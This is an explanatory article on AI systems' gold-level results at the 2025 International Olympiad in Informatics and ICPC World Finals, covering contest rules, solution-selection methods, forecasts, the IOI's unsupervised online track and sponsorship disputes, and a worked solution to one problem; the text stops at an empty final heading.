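# AI results at the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals in 2025

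## What are the two contests, and what had AI achieved and been expected to achieve in them?

In August 2025, a system of OpenAI models scored at gold-medal level on the tasks of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*). At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku on 4 September, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge declared a clean victory for AI.

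Both events are competitive programming contests. Contestants get short, exactly stated problems and write programs that must solve them within limits on running time and memory. An automatic judge runs each program they send (a "submission") on hidden tests. The contests are convenient for measuring AI because nobody has to mark anything by hand. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky called them "just sort of a way to benchmark progress" in eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted on the day of the ICPC announcement.

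### How the contests work

The IOI is an individual contest to which each country can send up to four students. On each of two days, they have five hours to solve three tasks. Each task is worth 100 points, which the organisers split among subtasks. These are restricted versions of the same problem, for instance with smaller inputs, so a student who doesn't find the fast algorithm can still earn points with a slow one. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task and see brief feedback on each, such as "time limit exceeded". Their score counts their best attempt on each subtask and doesn't depend on how early they finish.

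The 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics took place in Sucre, Bolivia, with 330 contestants from 84 countries. Its official statistics list 28 gold medals, for scores of at least 438.30 out of 600. Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the threshold varies with the difficulty of the tasks (it was about 360 in 2024), and a gold-medal score can be well below the winner's.

The ICPC is for university teams. Three students share one computer for five hours. There is no partial credit, so a program that fails a single hidden test earns nothing. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and penalty time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds to a team's penalty time the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted program, plus 20 for every earlier rejected submission on that problem.

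The University of Tokyo, for example, placed second of the 139 teams in Baku. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), its team solved ten problems, at minutes 17, 25, 34, 66, 72, 95, 126, 184, 206 and 271, which add up to 1,096. The judge rejected one program for problem J before accepting the next at minute 72, and the 20-minute penalty brought the total to 1,116. Beijing Jiaotong University also solved ten problems, but its times added up to 1,285 minutes, and seven rejected submissions added another 140, for a total of 1,425 and third place. An eighth rejection, on problem C, added no penalty because the team never solved that problem.

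These rules suit an AI entrant a little awkwardly. The three students on an ICPC team take turns at one keyboard, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and neither contest's scoring penalizes the use of more computation. The IOI's cap of 50 submissions does limit an AI entrant, since a model can easily write more programs than that.

### How a reasoning model attacks a problem

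The 2025 systems are built on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. El-Kishky compared the result to a person working on something hard: "maybe they go down wrong directions to dead ends, they course correct".

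For a contest problem, the model first generates candidate programs. Each run is partly random, so a hundred runs can produce many different approaches. During a run, the model can also test its code and fix it if it crashes or gives the wrong answer on the sample tests.

However, there are few sample tests, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong. To catch such errors, the model can write a second, brute-force program that tries every possibility. This program is too slow for the real inputs but easy to get right. The model runs both programs on thousands of tiny random inputs, and if their outputs differ, there is a bug.

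The system then chooses which programs to send to the judge, a step called solution selection. When several candidates pass every available test, one useful signal is whether their outputs agree, because correct programs must all produce the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. Finally, the system submits, and it can use a rejection to help decide what to try next. All of these steps use test-time compute, which is computation spent while the model works on the problem rather than during training.

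### The record before August 2025

*Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, first published on 2 February 2022, presented an early system of this kind from DeepMind, which later became Google DeepMind. According to the research summary *Competitive Coder*, AlphaCode generated a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests, which left thousands. A second model then generated 50 test inputs. The system grouped programs with identical outputs and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. In ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a website where programmers compete regularly for a chess-style rating, its average rank was 54% of the way down a field of 5,000, about the level of a median competitor. A successor, AlphaCode 2, beat about 85% of competitors.

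Three years after AlphaCode, OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, described its own entry at the IOI of 2024. The system, o1-ioi, started from o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it further on hard programming problems and wrapped it in a selection procedure that the team had designed by hand:

- The team split every task into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. (One passage of the paper gives that number per subtask, another per problem.)
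- The model wrote generators of random test inputs, plus checkers to confirm that the inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. An input survived if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
- Programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs, 256 of them per subtask, went into one cluster.
- A formula ranked the clusters, using a learned estimate of program quality and deductions for failed tests. The team had tuned its weights on tasks from earlier olympiads.
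- The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, going round the subtasks from the hardest down. Whenever it solved a subtask, it used that success to discard candidates for harder subtasks that contained it.

o1-ioi scored 213 points under the contest's limits of ten hours and 50 submissions per task, which put it in the 49th percentile, narrowly short of a bronze medal. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per task from the same pool would have averaged 156 points, so the selection method added 57.

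OpenAI also calculated that with 10,000 submissions per task and no selection, its entrant would have scored 362.14 points, just over the gold threshold. This shows that the entrant had already generated many good programs that the selection procedure missed. It doesn't show that the entrant could tell which programs were right, because when it can submit everything, the judge does that for it.

| System, on the IOI 2024 tasks | Submissions per task | Selection | Score (of 600) |
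|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built clustering and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | most test-time compute | 395.64 |

The last row comes from a later test on the same six tasks. OpenAI gave a version of its next model, o3, the full problem statements without dividing them into subtasks. It sampled 1,024 programs per task and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions reached gold-medal level within the submission limit. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning had made the hand-built methods unnecessary, and noted that o3 had learned the brute-force check during training.

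Strictly speaking, I would not call that selection-free, because people still chose the rule "submit the ones it worked on longest." But the rule is very crude and requires no knowledge of how the IOI scores its tasks. My bigger reservation is that OpenAI ran this test itself, after the contest. It reports that the model's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search of that data found none of the tasks.

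Codeforces ratings also rose steeply, from 808 for GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, to 1673 for o1, 2214 for o1-ioi with its full selection procedure, and 2724 for o3. The o3 rating is higher than those of 99.8% of competitors.

A human still won the most public match of the following summer. AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, held the heuristics division of its World Tour Finals in Tokyo on 16 July 2025. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) advertised an exhibition match, "Humans vs AI", against a model from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours for a single problem and could resubmit as often as every five minutes. The Decoder later reported that the model worked without human help and took an early lead, but lost it midway. Przemysław Dębiak,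 a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, finished first with 1,812,272,558,909 points. The model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, a gap that GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* put at about 9.5%.

Those enormous scores reflect a different kind of problem. In a heuristics contest, entrants keep improving an approximate answer until time runs out, whereas the IOI and ICPC require exact solutions. Second place in Tokyo is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do at either, although it came from a live event with an outside organiser, unlike o3's score on the 2024 tasks.

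### What forecasters expected

Since 13 September 2022, volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus had been predicting when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The final median from 42 forecasters in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) was 28 November 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, about ten months before that median and half a year before OpenAI's result on the 2025 tasks.

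A linked question on Manifold, where people trade on predictions with play money, was *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*. It set a deadline of 1 January 2026 and required the same time limits and judging rules as for human contestants, no internet access, and tasks from the most recent olympiad. Traders put the chance at 87% at one point before the market resolved to "yes" on 18 April 2025. A trader cited o3's score on the 2024 tasks as evidence. It is debatable whether that test met every condition, because OpenAI says it followed the official rules but specifies only the limit on submissions. Judged by the August result instead, the forecasters were still too cautious, but by less than four months.

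In a Manifold market with a deadline one year earlier, traders at one stage gave AI a 29% chance of gold. The doubters were right, since o1-ioi scored 213 points. One trader had asked in the comments whether a gold reached by a method then circulating on social media would count, and another replied that the IOI allows only 50 submissions per problem. That limit accounts for the whole difference between o1-ioi's 213 points and the 362.14 it scored when the limit was relaxed.

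By June 2025, predicting a gold medal was no longer bold. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) tested then-current models on tasks from past contests and compared their scores with the historical medal thresholds. The best results reached silver level at the IOI and gold level at the ICPC World Finals. The researchers expected gold-level performance across such contests "in the near future", and AI systems achieved it within about three months.

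OpenAI's leaders were aiming higher than a gold medal. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, met students in Tokyo on 3 February 2025 (University of Tokyo, *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students*, 2025). Altman said there that o3 ranked as the 175th best competitive programmer in the world, that an internal model ranked around 50th, and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Weil was more confident in a podcast interview that Lifeboat Foundation (2025) posted in March. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* reports that he expected AI to overtake human programmers before the end of 2025, "at least by the competitive coding benchmark".

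How well these two forecasts did depends on the contest. In Baku, OpenAI's system beat every human team, but at the IOI the best students stayed ahead. On Codeforces, the ranking that Altman's numbers appear to refer to, The Algorithmic Bridge still counted at least a few dozen people above the top models after Baku. A page from Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* shows that traders saw a 25% chance of an AI passing the best human rating, 3985, by the end of 2025. They saw the same chance of AI beating the humans at AtCoder in July, which it did not do.

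Forecasts of practical programming, by contrast, were too high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median participant in a survey expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, but the actual result was 80.9%.

The most detailed evidence for scepticism appeared in June 2025, weeks before the IOI. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests while the contests were running, so that models could not have seen published solutions. They sorted the problems by Codeforces difficulty rating, where a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. With one attempt per problem and no external tools, the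 best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, and none of the 20 models solved any of the hard ones.

Olympiad medallists on the team also examined how the models failed. They compared 125 rejected programs from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with 125 from people of similar rating, and found that most of the model's mistakes were in the idea behind the program, while its coding was relatively good. Models did best on problems that can be solved with a known technique or a careful derivation, and badly on those that depend on a single observation.

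A Codeforces problem called Colouring Game illustrates the difficulty. Two players take turns repainting pairs of neighbouring cells in a row of red and blue ones, and the program must determine who wins. Each pair must include at least one cell of the player's own colour. If one colour has more cells, its player always wins. If the numbers are equal, a contestant can compute small cases by brute force and notice that the values eventually repeat every 34 steps. The program then takes about twenty lines, but memorised algorithms are not enough to solve the problem without noticing the pattern.

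Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores owed more to precise coding and tools than to superior reasoning. This seems sound for the models they tested, and it is compatible with o3's gold-level score, which depended on 1,024 programs per task and on code execution, but it was a poor guide to the next few months. They had found that extra attempts helped a good deal overall but barely helped on the hard tier, so more attempts alone would probably not have been enough for those models to succeed at the World Finals in Baku. OpenAI's entry there combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, neither of which was among the 20 in the study.

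## What did OpenAI's system do at the IOI, and who checked it?

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 of 600 points on the six tasks of the 2025 olympiad, about 95 points above the threshold for gold. Only five of the 330 students in Sucre scored higher. The breakdown by task comes from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), by Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia. They later tried the same tasks with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

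| Task | OpenAI | Winner | Best silver medallist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 100 | 44.83 |
| World Map | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 65 | 91.23 | 72.89 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 | 436.72 |

The system solved three tasks completely. Of the 66.71 points it missed, 35 were on Migrations, where even the winner, Hengxi Liu, scored below 100. The best silver medallist, who missed gold by less than two points and ranked below the system, outscored it on Migrations and World Map but did far worse on Obstacles for a Llama.

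The sixth place for OpenAI's system is an unofficial rank, based on comparing its result with the students' results. The IOI's statistics list only the human contestants.

### The system and its conditions

OpenAI said its system worked within the students' limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per task. It also said the system could not use the internet or look things up in a store of documents (retrieval), and that its only tool was a basic terminal for running code.

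OpenAI entered an ensemble, in which several models propose solutions to the same problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), these were general-purpose models, and OpenAI had not trained one specifically for the IOI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the strongest was the model that had reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad in July. The team used it unchanged because their evaluations showed it was also good at programming.

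OpenAI's statement rules out a specialised model like o1-ioi, but it leaves open how much competitive programming the 2025 models were trained on. A general-purpose reasoning model can train on many contest problems without anyone preparing it for the IOI in particular.

The system used another model and what The Decoder calls "a basic heuristic" to choose which programs to submit, instead of o1-ioi's elaborate hand-built procedure. Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any selection procedure the team could build around it.

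The new system did much better than o1-ioi. Raw scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks change every year, but o1-ioi earned about 59% of the points needed for gold in 2024, while the new system earned about 122% of the 2025 threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from more computation. Samadi and colleagues noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or its compute budget. OpenAI also had not published how many models were in the ensemble or how many programs they wrote.

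### Who watched the AI entrants?

AI companies could enter the 2025 olympiad in two ways, set out in a draft that the IOI's International Committee, which oversees the olympiad, discussed on 28 July (IOI, 2025). On-site entries ran at the venue, where staff checked, among other things, that they had no internet access. Online entries ran wherever the company chose, and the IOI verified them "only by the honour system".

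OpenAI entered online. One other company entered on-site, but the minutes don't name it, or any other AI entrant.

The number of online entrants is unclear. Sun Teck Tan, the IOI's president, first told the committee that there were two, and that they would start an hour after the students on each contest day. A few days later he told the General Assembly, where the national delegations meet, that there were four, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). More companies may have joined in between, or the first figure may have been incomplete. The minutes don't explain the late start.

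The IOI allowed online entries against the advice of its own specialists. According to IOI's *Minutes of the 24-28 March 2025 Meetings* (2025), the technical committee, which looks after the contest's computer systems, thought the only fair arrangement was for companies to bring their own hardware to the venue and have no outside communication. The scientific committee, which oversees the tasks, was planning only for that arrangement. The minutes don't explain why the IOI then accepted online entrants as well.

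### What the judge could and could not establish

The lack of supervision gives little reason to doubt the points. Before the olympiad, the technical committee added an interface for AI contestants to the contest's automatic judge. A program, whoever wrote it, is correct on the judge's hidden tests if it passes them all.

According to IOI's *Grading Environment*, the judge ran submissions on machines identical to the students' own. A slow algorithm therefore couldn't pass because of a company's computing power, though that power could help the company find a faster one.

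The judge can also enforce some of the contest's other rules. IOI's *Contest Rules* capped the number of submissions and limited students to one a minute on each task until the last 15 minutes. A server that receives every program can count them and record when they arrive. The organisers were therefore able to check OpenAI's claims about its submissions and timing, but the minutes don't record that anybody did, and they contain no AI scores.

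The judge could not verify that the system worked without human help. Someone at OpenAI's offices could have picked the best candidate programs, told the models to concentrate on a neglected subtask, or restarted an unproductive run, and the submissions would have looked the same. The judge also could not detect whether the models had internet access.

Human help with selection alone could raise a system's score considerably, even if the helper wrote no code. Perfect selection would have added about 149 points to o1-ioi's score on the 2024 tasks, though nobody choosing by hand under time pressure would gain all of them.

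Leaks were another concern, because delegation leaders received the tasks the evening before each contest day to translate them. The students were quarantined on contest mornings, but the IOI had no comparable control over an online entrant. The scientific committee later named leaked tasks and human intervention as the two kinds of cheating that rules for AI entrants had to exclude.

Nothing in the minutes suggests that OpenAI did any of this, and there are reasons to believe its account. If it had cheated, it would have had to trust every employee involved to keep quiet. A higher score from newer models is also not surprising, because o3 had already reached gold-medal level in OpenAI's own test on the 2024 tasks. But the only evidence from the IOI that no human helped is OpenAI's own statement.

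### The publicity terms and OpenAI's announcement

The 28 July draft also included terms for how companies could publicise their results. Benjamin Burton, a committee member and former president, had warned that the International Mathematical Olympiad suffered an "immense backlash" over AI companies that summer. He hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines" at the students' expense.

| Drafted term for online entrants | OpenAI's announcement |
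|---|---|
| Wait until 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August, a week after the start of the closing ceremony | Came on 11 August |
| Don't mention other AI companies | Named none, but claimed first place among the AI entrants |
| State that nobody verified or supervised the entry with regard to human interaction | Described it as an entry in the online track; The Decoder's report contains no such disclaimer |
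| State that the entry followed the students' time and submission limits | Did so |

Under the draft, publication also required the IOI's approval, which the IOI was not to withhold unreasonably, and every entrant was asked for a detailed account of any human interaction. The minutes don't record whether OpenAI obtained the approval or supplied the account.

At the committee's first meeting in Sucre, Tan said that no company had signed an agreement and that protocols existed only for the on-site entrant, so the missing disclaimer should not be called a breach of contract. The committee later raised no concerns about the draft, and Tan announced the one-week wait to the General Assembly, but there is no record of OpenAI accepting the other terms. The two sides may also have agreed on different wording afterwards, since Luca Versari of the technical committee had offered to be the companies'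 point of contact.

Whatever OpenAI had agreed to, the omission matters because readers who haven't seen the IOI's rules would not guess that "online track" also meant the entry was unsupervised. The term sounds like it only describes where the system ran.

The claim to first place is harder to judge. It names no other company, so it follows the wording of the draft rule, but it makes the kind of comparison the rule seems meant to prevent. It also has limited value because the IOI's minutes and statistics don't give the other entrants' names or scores. At least one of them competed under stricter conditions than OpenAI did, with staff watching and no internet connection.

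### Sponsorship and the delegates' complaints

In March, Tan had proposed an AI contest, inviting companies to "battle" for a fee. Two committee members, Fredrik Niemelä and Eduard Kalinicenko, agreed to write a concrete proposal. The invitations instead resulted from sponsorship talks Tan held with Versari and the treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers. Tan acknowledged in July that this had happened independently of the committee.

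OpenAI was one of the olympiad's new sponsors. Tan thanked it in his report to the General Assembly, along with the trading firm Hudson River Trading and a company called DianMao. The IOI (2025) conference programme lists a "Sponsor Talk" by Oleg Mur and Alexander Wei of OpenAI on 30 July, during the olympiad, about the path from competitive programming to reasoning models.

Schrijvers told the committee that AI companies were paying "substantial" amounts for the competition, but that the figures were part of private sponsorship agreements. The delegates of Mexico and Canada asked how much but didn't get a number. Niemelä said only that he felt it was not enough.

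Sponsorship created a conflict of interest in the parts of the arrangement that depended on people, though it couldn't change the verdicts of an automatic judge. The IOI was supposed to supervise companies and approve their publicity while taking their money. It was also in a weak position to be strict with them. Preparations in Bolivia had run into serious trouble, and Tan told the committee that without its global sponsors there might have been no IOI in 2025.

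Tan told the assembly he wanted the trial to measure the state of AI in competitive programming, encourage responsible AI development and foster collaboration between humans and AI. He also presented it among his ideas for raising revenue, and later said that income from future AI contests could fund other IOI projects.

Many delegates were angry, mainly because nobody had told them. On the eve of the first contest day, Tan apologised for the lack of communication and called it his oversight. Luxembourg's delegation said its main concern was transparency. New Zealand's delegation wanted the full assembly to debate and vote on the matter. Australia's delegation pointed to AI companies' social media claims about other competitions and asked the committee to enforce its publicity rules strongly.

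Some members of the International Committee objected instead to AI competing at the same time as the students, though they accepted that people would inevitably try it on the tasks after the contest.

In a straw poll that evening, a solid majority of the assembly said they were "mostly okay" with going ahead the next day. By then the practical alternative was to cancel at a few hours' notice, and the delegates made clear that the poll didn't imply support for future AI contests. New Zealand's delegation later moved to remove Tan as president, citing the lack of transparency among its reasons. Most of the debate was about its other reasons, which were unrelated to AI. The motion needed a two-thirds majority and failed, with 39 votes for, 34 against and three abstentions.

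### The push for on-site entry

In a group discussion later in the week, the delegates were much more favourable to the idea itself, backing future AI contests by 32 votes to 1 in another straw poll. The minutes record "a very strong push for this to be onsite only". The delegates also wanted ethical guidelines and IOI control over the public messaging.

In the same round of discussions, the participants rejected two of Tan's other proposals, so they weren't simply approving everything. They opposed a contest for younger children by 20 to 2 and a paid parallel contest for students outside the official teams by 15 to 7. So the complaints before the first contest day seem to have been more about how the organisers had introduced AI at the olympiad than about AI being there.

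The scientific committee agreed about supervision, and its report after the olympiad recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site AI results from then on, which would exclude an entry like OpenAI's. The committee's chair, Agustín Santiago Gutiérrez, had told the assembly that companies should bring their own hardware and that the IOI should monitor them and enforce the limits. He added that this would mean extra work for the committees and would be worth doing only if the IOI benefited very significantly.

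On-site entry also has drawbacks for the companies. They could use only the hardware they could transport, which might rule out the largest systems, and they would depend on the venue. In Sucre, the contest building lost power for 20 minutes on the first day, and its diesel generator failed. Tan still wanted an AI contest at the next olympiad, but according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), he intended to run it "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025".

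## What did the two systems do in Baku, and how do they compare with the human teams?

A month after the olympiad in Sucre, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both entered the ICPC World Finals. They said nothing about it publicly for thirteen days, then announced their results five minutes apart on 17 September, as jonathanirvings noted in a Codeforces thread.

### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI took part on-site with GPT-5, which was already released, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model. Both models wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. OpenAI's team received the problems in the same PDF as the students, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's programs in parallel with the students' programs.

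GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the judge accepted its first program for each. The experimental model solved the hardest problem, on which the judge rejected eight programs before accepting the ninth. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed to Willison that the models could compile and test their code in a closed environment but had no internet access.

A stronger model picked GPT-5's 11 solutions from an unknown number of programs, so a ChatGPT subscriber who pasted in the problems might not have got 11 right answers. One user in the Codeforces thread doubted that the public version could solve Problem C, and another asked how many programs the system had generated in all.

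OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system chose its submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", meaning no selection method built for the contest. By his account, OpenAI had dropped the heuristic it used at the IOI a month earlier.

### Gemini's entry

Google DeepMind ran an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think remotely, starting ten minutes after the students. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It did not solve the other two problems in the roughly two hours that remained.

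Several Gemini agents worked on each problem. Each agent proposed a solution, ran tests on it in a terminal, and then revised it based on all the agents' attempts. A user in jonathanirvings' thread counted 17 submissions to the judge for the ten solved problems.

Lin and Cheng add that a similar version reached gold-medal level on the problems from the 2023 and 2024 finals. Those were internal tests on old problems, so the live result in Baku is better evidence.

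### What the ICPC confirmed

The ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted programs were complete and that the judge had accepted them. Its review did not cover Google's system, processes or underlying model, as Lin and Cheng state in their announcement.

The ICPC published a separate page about OpenAI's entry, which several users quoted in jonathanirvings' thread. According to the page, OpenAI solved all 12 problems "under ICPC oversight"; one user wondered what that oversight had involved. The page also mentions a "special AI test environment added to the Local Judge" and says that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

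That last phrase qualifies OpenAI's claim, reported by The Decoder, that its system competed under the same conditions as the students. The problems, five-hour limit and judging were the same, but the computing environment wasn't. It also shows that "on-site" doesn't by itself mean that anyone verified a system was offline. At the IOI, staff checked that the on-site entrant was offline, whereas the evidence that OpenAI's models were offline in Baku is El-Kishky's word.

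For how the systems produced their programs, outsiders therefore depend on the companies, as they did at the IOI.

### The scoreboard, problem by problem

The human figures below come from the ICPC's final scoreboard, and the problem names come from the published problem set (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system solved every problem, so the table has no column for it.

| Problem | Teams that solved it (of 139) | First human solution (minute) | St. Petersburg (minute) | Gemini |
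|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: A-Skewed Reasoning | 45 | 73 | 255 | solved |
| B: Blackboard Game | 8 | 53 | 53 | apparently missed |
| C: Bride of Pipe Stream | 0 | none | not solved | solved |
| D: Buggy Rover | 138 | 14 | 37 | solved |
| E: Delivery | 20 | 113 | 150 | solved |
| F: Herding Cats | 135 | 17 | 20 | solved |
| G: Lava Moat | 2 | 270 | 298 | apparently missed |
| H: Score Values | 66 | 71 | 195 | solved |
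| I: Slot Machine | 135 | 23 | 42 | solved |
| J: Stacking Cups | 128 | 35 | 81 | solved |
| K: Treasure Map | 72 | 69 | 128 | solved |
| L: Walking on Sunshine | 138 | 6 | 19 | solved |

St. Petersburg State University won by solving every problem that any human team solved. It solved its eleventh, G, on the third attempt, at minute 298 of 300. The only other team to solve G was the National University of Singapore, which finished 25th. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign submitted 16 programs for G, and the judge rejected them all.

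Apart from C, the two problems Gemini missed were the hardest for the students. In Blackboard Game, one of the two, players take turns and the program must find a winning first move. It resembles the Colouring Game problem that Zheng and colleagues used to show where models fail. Contestants could solve Blackboard Game by working out a strategy or by spotting a pattern in small cases. One missed problem is not much evidence that this weakness persisted, especially since OpenAI's system solved the same problem.

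OpenAI's announcement did not name the problem that took nine submissions. G is the most likely candidate. C almost certainly wasn't it, because users in jonathanirvings' thread understood OpenAI to be crediting GPT-5 with C, and GPT-5 solved every problem except the hardest.

The AI systems' accuracy was high but within the range of the human teams. OpenAI's system solved 12 problems with 20 submissions, while St. Petersburg solved 11 with 21 and Tokyo solved ten with only 11. Across all teams, the judge accepted 887 of 1,877 submissions, or 47%.

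Gemini differed from the students more clearly in speed. At minute 45, no human team had solved more than four problems. Even at minute 55, which allows for Gemini's late start, the leading human team, St. Petersburg, had solved five, compared with Gemini's eight.

### Would Gemini really have come second?

Lin and Cheng give Gemini's combined time for its ten problems as 677 minutes and conclude that it would have ranked second among the university teams. Tokyo, the actual runner-up, also solved ten problems, with a combined time of 1,116 minutes.

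They don't say whether 677 includes the 20-minute penalties for rejected programs, or whether the clock started with the students or with Gemini. Gemini reportedly solved C within 30 minutes, seven others within 45 and the last two within 180. Those times add up to at most 705 minutes, and would reach 677 only if nearly every solution came close to its limit. So the figure probably includes the penalties, the late start or both.

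The ranking would stay the same even if the system's 677-minute total left out both the penalties for rejected submissions and the ten extra minutes on each problem. The system made seventeen submissions and solved ten problems, so at most seven submissions were rejected, which would add up to 140 minutes. The extra ten minutes per problem would add another 100. The total would then be at most 917 minutes, still about 200 fewer than Tokyo's.

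Gemini places second only if OpenAI's system is left out of the ranking. A combined ranking would have OpenAI first, St. Petersburg second and Gemini third, because St. Petersburg solved one more problem than Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) incorrectly puts the two AI systems first and second. Both systems clearly reached gold-medal level, since the ICPC gave gold to four teams and the fourth, Tsinghua University, solved nine problems.

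Penalties don't affect OpenAI's place, because solving 12 problems beats solving 11 at any speed. One user in the Codeforces thread found some of its solving times suspicious, because the system had apparently solved C before L, which 138 teams solved, and had taken longer over D and H than over C. Another user replied that it could have worked on all the problems in parallel, which would also explain why the solutions arrived so close together. The problems that students find easy may also not be the ones a model solves fastest.

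### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Bride of Pipe Stream, a factory pours a liquid into a network of up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, which leads downhill to at most three reservoirs. At each station, the operator can split the liquid among the outgoing ducts in any proportion. Each duct passes on what it receives in fixed percentages, and some of the liquid may leak away. The program has 12 seconds to find the most liquid that the worst-supplied reservoir can get.

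Trying every setting is impossible because each split can take infinitely many values. Gemini instead reversed the question, as a small example shows.

Suppose one unit of flow divides between two reservoirs, with a share x going to the first and 1 − x to the second. The first is half the size of the second, so they fill at rates 2x and 1 − x. A larger x speeds up the first and slows down the second, so the slower of the two rates is highest when they are equal, at x = 1/3, where both are 2/3.

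Now give the first reservoir a weight w and the second a weight 1 − w, and maximise the weighted average of the rates:

w · 2x + (1 − w) · (1 − x)

This is an easier problem. For any fixed w, the expression is linear in x, so its maximum lies at one end and there is no need to split the flow. Sending everything to the first reservoir gives 2w and sending everything to the second gives 1 − w, so the maximum is the larger of the two.

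An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so the maximum for any choice of weights is a ceiling on the answer to the original problem. Equal weights give a ceiling of 1, which is too high. The ceiling is lowest when 2w = 1 − w, which gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and a ceiling of exactly 2/3, the same answer found directly.

The minimax theorem guarantees that the lowest ceiling equals the true answer in the full problem too. It applies because the operator can blend any two settings of the network into a third, so the achievable combinations of flows form a convex set, with no gaps or dents.

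Lin and Cheng, who call the weights "priority values", outline the rest of the method, and a worked solution in the archive *ICPC 2025* fills in the details:

1. Choose weights for the reservoirs that add up to 1.
2. Find the best weighted total for those weights by dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the results. The program starts at the lowest station and works upward. One unit of liquid in a duct is worth the sum of each fixed percentage times the value of the place it leads to: the weight, for a reservoir, or the value already computed, for a lower station. A station is worth as much as its best duct.
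3. Search for the weights that make the value of the top station as small as possible. As the weights vary, this value traces a bowl with a single bottom. Ternary search compares two points inside an interval, discards the outer third next to the higher one, and repeats.
4. With three reservoirs, two weights can vary freely, since the third must make up the total. The program nests one search inside another: for every trial value of the first weight, it runs a complete search over the second.

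The second sample case in the problem statement is small enough to check by hand. One station has three ducts. The first delivers 50% of its liquid to reservoir 1, the second delivers 50% to reservoir 2, and the third delivers 40% to reservoir 1 and 60% to reservoir 2. With weight w on reservoir 1 and 1 − w on reservoir 2, the ducts have weighted totals of 50w, 50 − 50w and 60 − 20w. The maximum of these totals is lowest at w = 6/7, where the first and third both equal 42.857, the official answer. The operator achieves it by sending 5/7 of the liquid down the third duct and 2/7 down the first.

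The search is fast enough because each trial needs only one pass through the network. The program in *ICPC 2025* uses golden-section search, which is closely related to ternary search, and makes about 6,700 passes for three reservoirs.

Each technique here is standard. The hard part is recognising that the minimax theorem applies to a plumbing problem and then combining the techniques. This is similar to the careful derivations that suited the models Zheng and colleagues tested.

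Both AI systems solved C and no human team did, but that also doesn't show the problem was beyond the students' ability. Only four teams submitted a program for it, once each. Teams have to decide how to spend their five hours, and most had easier problems left to solve.

### Was it a fair contest?

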